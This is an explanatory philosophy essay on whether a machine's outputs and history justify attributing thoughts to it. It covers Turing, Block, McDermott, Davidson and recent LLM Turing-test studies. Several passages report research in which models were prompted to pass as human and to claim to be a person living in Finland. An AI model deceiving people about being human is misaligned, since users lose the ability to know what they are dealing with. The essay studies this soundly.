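# Interaction History and Output Behaviour as Evidence for Attributing Thoughts to a Machine

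## What is being asked, and what kinds of evidence there are

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a machine can have thoughts and how anyone could tell. Chatbots have made these everyday questions. Suppose someone making tea messages a chatbot, which replies, "The kettle is still hot." If a friend in the kitchen said this, the listener would assume she believed it. The question is whether the reply justifies attributing the same belief to the chatbot and, if the reply alone does not, what else would.

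One approach to deciding whether a machine has thoughts is to examine its outputs and how coherent they are, as Alan Turing did in 1950 when he proposed a conversational test for machines. Another is to examine how the machine came to produce its sentences. The philosopher Donald Davidson took this second approach and argued against Turing that an observer cannot tell from words on a screen what a machine means, if it means anything, without knowing anything about how those words connect with the world. Large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, make the disagreement more pronounced because they write much as people do but have a history quite unlike any person's.

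People readily say that a chatbot "knows" or "thinks" something, but this does not settle whether it has thoughts. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) accepts such talk as a convenient way of making sense of a conversation, but he hesitates to use "belief" in its full sense. He thinks the word originally applied to situations in which someone finds something out and acts differently as a result, and a simple text-only chatbot cannot walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full. His reservation weakens gradually as developers add image input, then tools for fetching web pages or running code, then a real or simulated body. Many systems now in use have the first two. Whether a chatbot can believe that a pot is full therefore has no single answer for all chatbots, since it depends partly on whether the chatbot has a camera.

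### Thoughts, contents and attributions

In this debate, a thought is a belief, judgement, desire or other state directed at a proposition, such as the belief that it is raining. Philosophers also call it a propositional attitude. Its content is what it represents about the world, which determines when it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* distinguishes content from psychological type. Believing that it is raining differs from hoping that it is raining only in type, and from believing that it is sunny only in content. An attribution is an observer's claim that a system has a particular thought, and it can be wrong about the content or the type.

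A researcher can be wrong about which proposition a system represents or about the system's attitude to it, and both errors matter in practice. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" would be active both in a system representing *kill humans* and in one representing *don't kill humans*. A system that represents a war might believe that the war has broken out or might have it as a goal. Similarly, a researcher who finds that a model is processing something about kettles and heat has not yet shown that the model judges the kettle to be hot, because it might be supposing so for a story.

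Whether a system has any thoughts is a separate question from whether it has a particular thought. A dog's owner can be sure that the dog thinks without knowing whether it believes that her sister is at the door or only that somebody is. Likewise, someone can accept that language models have beliefs but deny that a particular model believes anything about a particular kettle. A sceptic about machine minds rejects all such attributions, so a single secure one would refute the sceptic.

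*Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes what a model knows from what we learn by using it. Passengers can learn from a railway timetable when a train leaves, although the timetable knows nothing. Similarly, a model's correct answer about the capital of France does not establish that the model knows the answer, so we cannot infer that it believes the answer on the grounds that knowing entails believing. The paper adds that even if a model's internal states represent the world, they need not be beliefs, because beliefs are only one kind of representation and have their own standards of correctness.

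### What makes an attribution true, and what justifies it

It is easy to confuse two questions: what makes it true that a system has a thought, and what gives an observer good reason to say so. The first is the constitutive question, and the second is the evidential question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's mosquito bite example, which it uses to illustrate dependence on the outside world, also shows the difference between evidence for a claim and what makes the claim true. A doctor sees a small red swelling and concludes that a mosquito has bitten her patient. The swelling is usually good evidence for this, but it is a mosquito bite because a mosquito made it. If a surgeon produced a mark with exactly the same intrinsic features, it would not be a mosquito bite.

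Theories of belief answer the constitutive question, and they demand different things. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) arranges several of them by how much they require of a believer's internal structure:

- Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. In the version that the paper takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a belief is a readiness to act in whatever ways would serve one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Someone who believes that the kettle is hot, and does not want a burn, picks it up by the handle.
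- Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its actions on the assumption that it is largely rational.
- Representationalists ask for more: something inside the system must stand for the proposition, perhaps a sentence in an inner code.

*AI Wellbeing* concludes that, on almost all the theories it considers, language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs and desires. Other theories add a condition about a mental state's history. They may require that the state arose through causal contact with the thing it is about, or that evolution or learning kept it because of what it did.

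What behaviour can show about belief depends on which of these theories one accepts. For a dispositionalist, a broad enough pattern of kettle-related behaviour is at least part of what the belief consists in. A representationalist treats the same pattern as evidence of the belief, which something else might have produced. Two observers can therefore agree about everything a chatbot has written and still disagree about whether it believes anything, and more transcripts will not resolve their disagreement.

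Agreement on the constitutive question does not settle the evidential one. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that language models may well have credences, which are degrees of confidence in propositions, though current evidence is inconclusive. It also argues that the usual tests might miss these credences even if they exist. The simplest test is to ask the model how confident it is. But text generation involves chance, so the model could have given a different number, and the one it gives may not match any credence the model has.

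Whether a machine has beliefs is a different question from whether it is conscious. Keeling and Street note that one can count a computational state as a credence without holding that the system feels anything. Chalmers expects consciousness to be much harder than belief to infer from computational facts, because the gap between a physical process and an experience is wider than the gap between that process and a state defined by its function. *AI Wellbeing* notes, however, that some dispositionalists count dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. On their view, one must settle whether a machine is conscious before settling whether it has beliefs.

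### Behavioural, historical and internal evidence

Chalmers lists the facts about a neural network that an interpreter might use: its structure, its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the temporary values it computes while running), its inputs and outputs, and its history. He also includes relevant facts about the network's surroundings. For the chatbot and the kettle, these facts come from three sources.

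Behavioural evidence is what the system outputs across many inputs, such as whether the chatbot also advises using a cloth, gives the same answer in French, or withdraws the claim on learning that the power has been off for three hours. Historical evidence concerns how the system came to produce the sentence, whether from a thermometer reading, the user's last message or phrases common in its training text. Internal evidence comes from reading the model's activations and weights, or altering them and observing what changes.

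Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of this evidence an interpreter may use. Davidson's interpreter, as Chalmers describes it, worked from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the person. Lewis's version was a thought experiment for human beings, since nobody has that much information about a brain. Chalmers argues that interpreters of an AI system can come close to having that much information. This is most true of the developer, as an outside observer of a commercial chatbot often has only the outputs.

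Outputs need careful interpretation even when there are many of them. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers a model that writes that a piece of software can be exploited but, when asked about its evidence, writes that its analysis does not justify that conclusion. The two statements may differ only because the prompts did, in which case there are no grounds yet for attributing an internal conflict to the model. According to the paper, the judgement that its analysis is inadequate should also govern the agent's other conduct, such as how it qualifies its conclusion and whether it requests verification.

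### How developers make and run a large language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mesh of simple units joined by adjustable weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In the first stage of training, developers have the network predict each next token in a vast body of text, often trillions of words (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A loss function penalises the network for giving a low probability to the token that actually followed, usually by the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text reads "The kettle is still hot" and the network gave "hot" a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.5. If it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts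 the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this across the text. Nobody enters facts by hand. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Developers next fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a narrower task. They use example prompts paired with good responses, then human rankings of alternative responses, to adjust the weights towards outputs people judge helpful, honest and harmless.

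A later stage is reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, usually writing out intermediate steps. A scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the update makes the steps of successful attempts more probable. The leading systems no longer fit the description in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), which said that language models were not trained to act in any environment or to reach any goal beyond predicting the next word. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, efforts to improve capabilities now focus increasingly on the stages after initial training.

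Once the model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed. The chatbot application passes the conversation so far to the network, which returns probabilities for the next token. The application picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back in, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model's context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents or tool results.

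Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, such as a sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from judgements active at a given moment. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the standing beliefs and the activations would encode the judgements. Training could have left in the weights something like the belief that kettles stay hot for a while after boiling, but not the belief that the user's kettle is hot now. If the chatbot judges that her kettle is hot, it must draw on something in the context window, perhaps her remark that she boiled it five minutes ago.

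### Three kinds of history and what each can do

The word "history" has more than one meaning in this debate. Interaction history is a system's own past causal dealings with objects and with other speakers. A household robot that has lifted kettles and heard people shout "careful" has a rich interaction history, while a text-only chatbot has little beyond its exchanges with users, which don't change its weights unless the developer later trains on them. Training history is the data, objectives and feedback that produced the present weights, and it includes many other people's accounts of handling kettles. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to separate, because a model that edits files and runs programs during training is dealing with more than text about them.

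The current conversation is the shortest of the three and often has the most direct influence on a reply, but it is hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that a change of context easily changes a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Suppose a user writes, "You are in my kitchen and I have just boiled the kettle." The reply "The kettle is still hot" would read the same whether the model had taken in the information or was continuing a scene.

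Externalists about content hold that the past can bear on an attribution by being part of what makes a thought the thought it is. In the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, contents depend "in a constitutive manner" on items in the external world. The best-known argument is Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Yet because each has lived among a different liquid, an Earth dweller who says "water quenches thirst" expresses a belief about H₂O, while her physical double on Twin Earth expresses one about XYZ.

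Some internalists reply that XYZ might count as a kind of water, and others that the doubles also share a "narrow" content which does not depend on their surroundings. In a 2009 survey cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism and 20% endorsed internalism. An argument that a chatbot lacks a thought because it lacks the right past therefore assumes externalism, which only about half of those philosophers favoured.

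A system's history can also be evidence of what it is able to do, without being part of what its thoughts are. Exposure to radiation gives a doctor reason to look for cancer, although cancer is a condition of the body and not of its past. Training data is evidence of this kind when it makes an ability unsurprising. Millière and Buckner remark, for example, that a model trained on thousands of chess games will naturally produce plausible moves. They also warn against inferring that a model only predicts tokens because its developers first trained it to do so. The training objective shaped the system but does not fully describe what it does.

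Finally, a machine's history can be a reason to distrust its behaviour as evidence. When a person says she is fairly sure of something, that is normally evidence that she is. But a language model is trained to reproduce human language, including reports of confidence, so it might produce the same report without being in that state. Keeling and Street set such self-reports aside for this reason, though they allow that the reports may be evidence under the right circumstances. This concern weakens the evidence but doesn't show that the state is absent. Similarly, if a test question appeared in the training text, a correct answer may show only that the model was trained on that question. Internalists have as much reason as externalists to discount that answer, because the objection is about what the answer is evidence for and doesn't depend on a theory of what determines content.

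## Turing's test and the lookup-table objection

Turing opened his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by asking whether machines can think, then replaced the question with one about a party game. Rapaport (2000) describes the rules in *How to Pass a Turing Test*. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, without seeing or hearing them. They answer in typed messages, and the interrogator must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator decide correctly. Turing then asked what would happen if a digital computer took the man's part. The machine succeeds if the interrogator decides wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman.

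Taken literally, Turing's description of the test requires the machine to imitate a man who is imitating a woman. Rapaport thinks Turing did not much care about this, because a later passage gives the woman's part to a man. In the usual modern version, a judge converses with a human and a machine, both claiming to be human, and has to pick out the human. In a simpler version, the judge converses with only one partner and has to decide whether it is a human or a machine.

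Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast about the machines of that date and not part of the criterion. People often mistake it for the pass mark.

### Why Turing chose conversation

Typed conversation hides a machine's looks and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant to whether it thinks. It also lets the interrogator raise almost any subject, from poetry to long division. Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think but lose because it thinks so differently from a man. Turing called this a very strong objection, but said nobody need worry about it if a machine could play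 the game well. Success is therefore much better evidence than failure, because a machine that fails may still think.

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded proof of consciousness in a 1949 lecture, saying that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same standard would stop anyone from knowing that other people think, but people assume by polite convention that everyone does. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious but doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine could think.

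He also suggested that Jefferson already accepted something like the game, because examiners use it to find out whether a student understands a poem or has learned it parrot-fashion. In his example, an examiner asks a poet whether "a summer's day" in a sonnet could be changed to "a spring day". The poet answers that it would not scan. The examiner proposes "a winter's day", which does scan, and the poet says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that a machine that kept giving such answers could not be a mere contrivance, such as a switch-operated recording of someone reading a sonnet. Block's later objection concerns a machine made entirely of recordings.

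In his last section, on learning machines, Turing discussed how a machine might come to play so well. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, since an adult mind results from its initial state, its education and its other experience. A teacher would reward and punish the machine and give it instructions in symbols. The machine would not need legs or eyes, because Helen Keller's education showed that teaching can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate with each other by some means. Turing remarked that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil. He treated education as a practical way to build a capable machine. The interrogator learns nothing about that education, and Turing, unlike Davidson later, did not make any particular past a condition of thinking.

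### Definition or evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether Turing was redefining "thinking" or proposing a way to detect it. Some of his wording suggests a redefinition. He wrote that the new questions "replace" the old one, which he called too meaningless to deserve discussion, and he expected people to speak freely of thinking machines by the end of the twentieth century. Rapaport thinks Turing's strategy was essentially to define cognitive capacities by the test. He compares the change Turing foresaw to the history of the word "fly". People once might have thought that flying required flapping wings, but they now readily say that aeroplanes fly, partly because the word's meaning has broadened and partly because the physics turned out to be the same.

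There is better support for reading the test as evidence of thinking than as a definition of it. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but "near enough for our present purposes". McDermott adds that Turing had designed an early chess program and would surely have allowed that a program could act intelligently without being able to speak. A definition of thinking in terms of the game would exclude such programs. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, also quoted by McDermott, find no sign in the text that Turing claimed more than that, in the actual world, any machine that does well in the game thinks.

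A machine that passes Turing's test could still turn out not to think if passing is evidence of thinking, but not if passing is what thinking means. Rapaport's account of why passing might be good evidence starts with how we infer that other people have minds. Each of us knows our own mind directly and infers other minds from behaviour that resembles our own. We make the same inference, from less information, about a stranger we only exchange messages with. The inference is inductive, so it could be wrong in a particular case, and its strength depends on what else could have produced the conversation.

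### Language models in the imitation game

For decades no program came close to passing. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The study covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

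Some models received a minimal prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and returns stock phrases. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

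| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators identified the human no better than chance. By this standard, both models with the persona passed in both groups. To answer the complaint that five minutes is too short, they repeated the test on GPT-5 and the same Llama model, with 205 Prolific workers and a fixed time of 15 minutes. Across all the studies, three systems were judged human at least 50% of the time when suitably prompted.

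How much this shows depends on what interrogators asked about. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few who typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions were the most accurate. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, but the same network won twice as often when given a shy persona that used slang. Those few lines of instruction probably did not double its capacity for thought. They changed how it wrote, and linguistic style was the reason interrogators gave most often for their verdicts.

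A win rate of 73% is odd, because interrogators who could see no difference between the players would pick the machine as the human half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that, on the logic of the test, a machine should never score above 50%, and that Jones and Bergen used a very simple version of it. The high score suggests that interrogators noticed a difference and took it as a sign of humanity.

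Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, observed this mistake. They ran a three-party test in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine and games of 30 to 100 minutes, and predicted that judges would identify it. Finnish is less common in training text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. The model wrote the prompt for its own role, but the researchers told it how long the human's answers were so that length would not reveal which was the machine. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial language as a sign of the human, but the model had usually written the colloquial reply, and only two of those judgements were right.

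Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. The judges scored 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. But there were only 36 verdicts, and the reported spread implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.36, so judges might have a modest ability to pick out the machine. Segersven and Henttonen also note that other versions of the test have produced different results.

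In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) examine whether a pass is due to the machine or the judge. A judge may fail because the texts contain no trace of their source, or because the judge misses a trace that is there. Over 3,800 people read pairs of short written answers about the characters in a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and tried to tell them apart. Their success was measured by d′, which is zero for guessing and rises with the ability to discriminate. For answers by GPT-4, people scored 1.36 when asked to find the machine and 1.10 when asked to find the human. For answers by GPT-5, they scored 0.77 and 0.27. But GPT-5 scored 2.09 and 2.01 when judging its own answers against human ones, and a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors identified the source with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5's answers therefore still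 contained traces of their source, though people found them harder to use than those in GPT-4's answers. Because the judges read single answers and did not take part in live chats, the results do not carry over directly to the imitation game.

Even from a clear pass, an observer could learn little about which thoughts a machine has. The Finnish prompt described the model as living in Finland and instructed it to say it was human if anyone asked. A judge who took the replies at face value would conclude that it had memories and a home, and that it believed it was a person. The same problem arises in Turing's original game, where the man also says false things about himself. A convincing performance may be evidence that something intelligent produced it, but it is a poor basis for inferring beliefs from individual sentences.

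### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that even perfect conversation would not be enough for thought. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever. He first objected to relying on a human judge, because whether something thinks should not depend on how gullible or prejudiced the judge is. ELIZA had fooled people in short conversations, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges might also reject an intelligent machine because its style was "machinish".

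Block therefore removed the judge and put the view in its strongest form, defining intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Because the definition requires only the capacity, it allows for an intelligent being that is paralysed or prefers to play dumb. It also covers every sequence of remarks, so a machine cannot qualify just by happening to be asked questions it can answer. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

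The machine depends on there being only finitely many typed conversations that can fit into an hour. A huge team of programmers, with unlimited time and money, lists them all and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies sound like one person, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Suppose the judge types, "Is the kettle still hot?" The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "It should be, I only just made tea." The judge answers, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. This continues for an hour. In a tidier version, the conversations form a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might say and one stored reply at the end of each branch.

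The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, so it meets the definition, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Two systems could therefore be alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one of them thinks. The difference must lie in how they process information, a view Block calls psychologism.

He does not require a thinker to process information as people do. If Martians traded and joked with us but turned out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, it would be chauvinism to deny that they think. His argument rules out only one way of producing behaviour. The machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which he tentatively connects with general principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits he cannot say much more about what this richness is.

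The argument applies to bodily behaviour as well as typed conversation. Block thinks that a being's senses could divide the world into finitely many distinguishable inputs, much as a digital camera does. Programmers could then, in principle, store a bodily response to every possible sequence of inputs, and the resulting robot would act in every situation as an intelligent person would. It would take a hot kettle by the handle, for example, as someone who believed the kettle was hot would. A dispositionalist about belief must therefore either accept that the robot believes the kettle is hot or add a condition on what goes on inside it.

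### The programmers' intelligence

Block's second reason for his verdict is that all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun and stored it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of the man's games comes from the grandmasters. This sounds like an argument from the machine's history, and if it were one, it would support the view that a system's past can determine whether it thinks.

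Two of Block's other remarks show that he judges a machine's intelligence by how it processes information, not by where it came from. In a footnote, he imagines that a cosmic accident rather than a programmer produced the same machine. Its replies would then echo nobody's intelligence, but he says it would be just as unintelligent because its processing would be just as elementary. He also allows that programmers could build a machine that learns and solves problems by itself. That machine's intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did much to produce it.

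The programmers still matter to what an observer should infer. A sensible reply is ordinarily evidence that whoever gives it is intelligent. Learning that someone else wrote the reply in advance weakens that evidence, because the writer's work explains the good conversation without supposing that the machine thinks. On Block's account, then, the machine's behaviour misleads us because of where its replies came from, but the machine is unintelligent because its processing is simple. When he says that intelligent behaviour is partly a matter of its causes, he means the causes that operate inside the system between the question and the answer. He does not require the system to have interacted with the things it discusses.

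### What the table would have to contain

For a rough estimate of the machine's size, suppose that ten different words could plausibly come next at each point in a conversation. A conversation of 1,000 words could then go in 10^1000 ways. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles, so even if each particle stored one conversation, they would hold only one in every 10^920. Block based his own estimate on the psychologist George Miller's count of English sentences. Assuming 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences, he arrived at 10^1500 possible conversations.

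The tree version is much smaller because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge writes half of the 1,000 words, about 10^500 branches remain, which is no more feasible. The assumption of ten plausible words also understates the size of the table. Interrogators who typed nonsense were among the most successful in Jones and Bergen's experiment, and an exhaustive table needs an entry for every nonsense message. McDermott lets the judge type anything up to 500 characters at a time. With 95 characters on the keyboard, there are about 10^989 messages of exactly that length, so a table covering only the judge's first message would be almost as large as the first estimate for the whole conversation.

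McDermott points out further requirements. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table must store the timing of each keystroke as well as the words. The test must have a fixed time limit, or no finite table would be enough. The judges must not compare notes, because a table with one reply per branch would give identical answers to two judges who asked the same questions.

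McDermott's main reply concerns how Block's lookup table might come to exist. He insists that the table must be exhaustive, because a vaguely imagined collection of tricks gives no assurance that the machine would pass. He also rules out a team of people acting out all the replies, since their thinking would confuse the issue. He then asks us to allow that cognitive science may one day produce a computational model of a human mind, at least apart from conscious experience. Programmers often make a program faster by having it look up results instead of calculating them. Automatic transformations of this kind, applied without limit to the model of a mind, could produce Block's table without any further creative work. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the model, and that anyone who attributes mental states to the model should also attribute them to the table.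 In his view, people find the machine stupid because they think of the trivial program that searches the table and ignore the table itself.

This argument makes Block's verdict less obvious, but it assumes that optimisation preserves mental states. Optimisation preserves the answers a program gives, and Block and McDermott disagree about whether the same answers guarantee the same mental states. Block thinks that some symbol-manipulating machines are intelligent, but denies that others are because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. In a model of Aunt Bertha's mind, a belief about rain might combine with a wish to stay dry and produce a remark about an umbrella. In the table there is only a position in the tree and a stored sentence about an umbrella. Someone who thinks that beliefs have to interact will side with Block, but someone who thinks that the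 table as a whole encodes those interactions in another form has reason to side with McDermott.

### Whether an impossible machine matters

Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but he replied that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If "intelligent" meant "able to converse sensibly", an unintelligent machine that could converse sensibly would be a contradiction, and Block thinks he has described such a machine without contradicting himself. This reply is fair when the claim under attack is a definition of thinking.

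The lookup-table objection has much less force if the test is a source of evidence. A counterfeit that hardly ever occurs, like the surgeon's imitation of a mosquito bite, does little to weaken the evidence. Copeland and Proudfoot similarly argue that because the table is too big to exist or to search in the real world, it threatens Turing only if he was defining "think". Something that converses well for an hour on any subject cannot be using an exhaustive table, so it must have some more efficient way of producing its replies.

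In discussion with Block, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding this requirement to the definition, so that intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosive growth in searching. Block answered that this concedes his point because it adds a condition on internal processing, and he is right about the definition. But an observer who treats conversation as evidence can accept psychologism and still infer things about how a machine works from what it says and the limits on storage.

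Smaller machines are a more serious worry than the complete table. Block observes that people misread questions, get bored and digress, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people could make do with fewer stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. McDermott would ask for proof that such a mixture could pass. ELIZA's 23% suggests that keyword tricks alone usually fail when the judge is also talking to a real person. The Llama model that scored 56% has 405 billion weights, far too few to store 10^500 replies, so it cannot be Block's machine. But its size does not show whether its processing has the richness Block had in mind, or how much of any one reply is retained from its training text.

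## Davidson's demand for a history of interaction

Davidson thought that an interrogator in Turing's game knows too little about what goes on around the machine, whereas Block's concern was with what goes on inside it. Davidson made this case in two essays from 1990, *Turing's Test* and *Representation and Interpretation*, both in his posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

Davidson shared much of Turing's outlook. He wrote that if a friend turned out after many years to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of and still count the friend as a person. Having hatched from an egg would not disqualify the friend either. He saw no certain reason in principle why a computer could not think. He doubted only that anyone could find out by exchanging typed messages with it.

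### The argument against Turing's test

Davidson first simplified the test by removing the human competitor. A contest rewards tricks, he thought, and its result depends on how clever the human player happens to be. And, as Turing had conceded, a machine that thinks might still lose. In his version, the interrogator converses with a single machine and has to decide whether it is thinking. His argument that the interrogator cannot decide runs as follows:

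1. For a machine's answers to show that it thinks, the machine must mean something by them.
2. Typed answers can show that the machine has the syntax of a language right, but they do not show whether it has a semantics, which is a connection between its words and things in the world.
3. An observer discovers a speaker's semantics by seeing which objects and events, in a world they share, cause the speaker's responses.
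4. A speaker has a semantics only if it has a history of dealings with objects and with other speakers.
5. A typed conversation reveals neither those causes nor that history, so it cannot show that the machine thinks.

The first premise depends on a peculiarity of Turing's set-up, the screen that hides from the interrogator whether he is talking to a person. Ordinarily we can see that somebody is a person, so we know that she thinks before we know what she thinks. The interrogator can only find evidence that the machine thinks by finding evidence of some particular thought in the meaning of its messages. But the words might mean something different to the machine, or nothing, even though their meaning seems obvious because they look like English.

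In arguing for the second premise, Davidson granted Turing that if the machine's sentences are grammatical, fit the questions and display an apparent knowledge of kettles, this cannot be an accident. He agreed that somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible. But that knowledge might belong to a programmer who understands English and has given the machine rules that connect words only with other words. The interrogator would then be right to treat "The kettle is still hot" as a meaningful sentence, but its meaning would come from the programmer. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, but many people who knew about kettles wrote its training text.

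As for the third premise, Turing's screen prevents us from using either of the two ways to learn what people mean. If we can see that the speaker is a person, we can infer that she learned her words in the usual way, among the things they stand for. Otherwise we have to watch her, noting what she says and what is happening when she says it.

Some critics accused Turing of behaviourism because he considered only outward evidence. Davidson made nearly the opposite complaint, that Turing's test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". He agreed with Turing that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the thing in front of him, and he did not ask to look inside the machine.

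The fourth premise concerns what a semantics requires, not only how to detect one. Davidson considered a computer whose sensors and program make it respond "That's a dog" whenever someone asks and a dog is in range. Its present responses match ours, but it has never encountered a dog before and has no memory of one. Davidson concluded that it cannot mean *dog* by "dog". He compared it to a person who learned the word from "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When this person first meets a dog and calls it a dog, he makes a mistake, because his word applies to cogs.

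The first three premises are enough for the conclusion about typed conversation, so someone can accept that conclusion and still reject the fourth premise. The demand for a history becomes important once the machine comes out from behind the screen.

### The test Davidson would allow

Davidson's amended test puts the machine in the open, where the interrogator can watch it interact with its surroundings as well as with him. The interrogator wants to know how the machine's answers depend on events that they both observe. In a kitchen, for example, he would check whether the machine says "The kettle is still hot" after someone boils it, stops saying so an hour later, and responds sensibly when someone swaps the kettle for a cold one.

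The machine's body now matters, which Turing had hoped to avoid. The machine must be able to respond to many of the features of the world that the interrogator notices, and the interrogator must be able to see that it does. Its senses need not work like ours, since blind people perceive the same objects as sighted people. But very large differences in perception, size or mobility would limit communication and, in Davidson's view, thought as well. He held that the ability to think comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child.

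How long the interrogator has to watch depends on what he already knows. We can infer a great deal about a person's past from a brief look at her, because we know in general how people come to speak. We lack this knowledge about machines, so the interrogator must either learn a machine's history from someone or observe it long enough to see some of that history happen. Davidson admitted that he could not say exactly what kind of history each kind of thought needs. His amended test therefore identifies where to look for evidence but sets no threshold for passing, so two interrogators could watch the same machine for a month and disagree about whether they had seen enough.

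### Radical interpretation

The third premise comes from Davidson's theory of how anyone understands anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains its central thought experiment, radical interpretation, in which an interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary or bilingual helper. She has to work out what the speaker's sentences mean and what he believes together, because she cannot know either without the other.

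She can recognise that the speaker holds certain sentences true without being able to translate them, so she starts there. Suppose he makes the same sounds whenever a freshly boiled kettle is nearby. She assumes he is mostly right about obvious things and provisionally takes the sounds to mean that the kettle is hot. She then tests this against his other remarks and his actions. If he makes the sounds and calmly grasps the metal, she must revise either the meaning she gave the sounds or the beliefs she attributed to him. Each revision helps with the next, and she continues until her interpretation fits together as a whole.

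The principle of charity is the assumption that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. An interpreter cannot interpret anyone without making this assumption, although any particular belief she attributes may turn out to be wrong.

The finished theory must yield, for every sentence of the speaker's language, a statement of when it is true:

*s* is true in language L if and only if *p*

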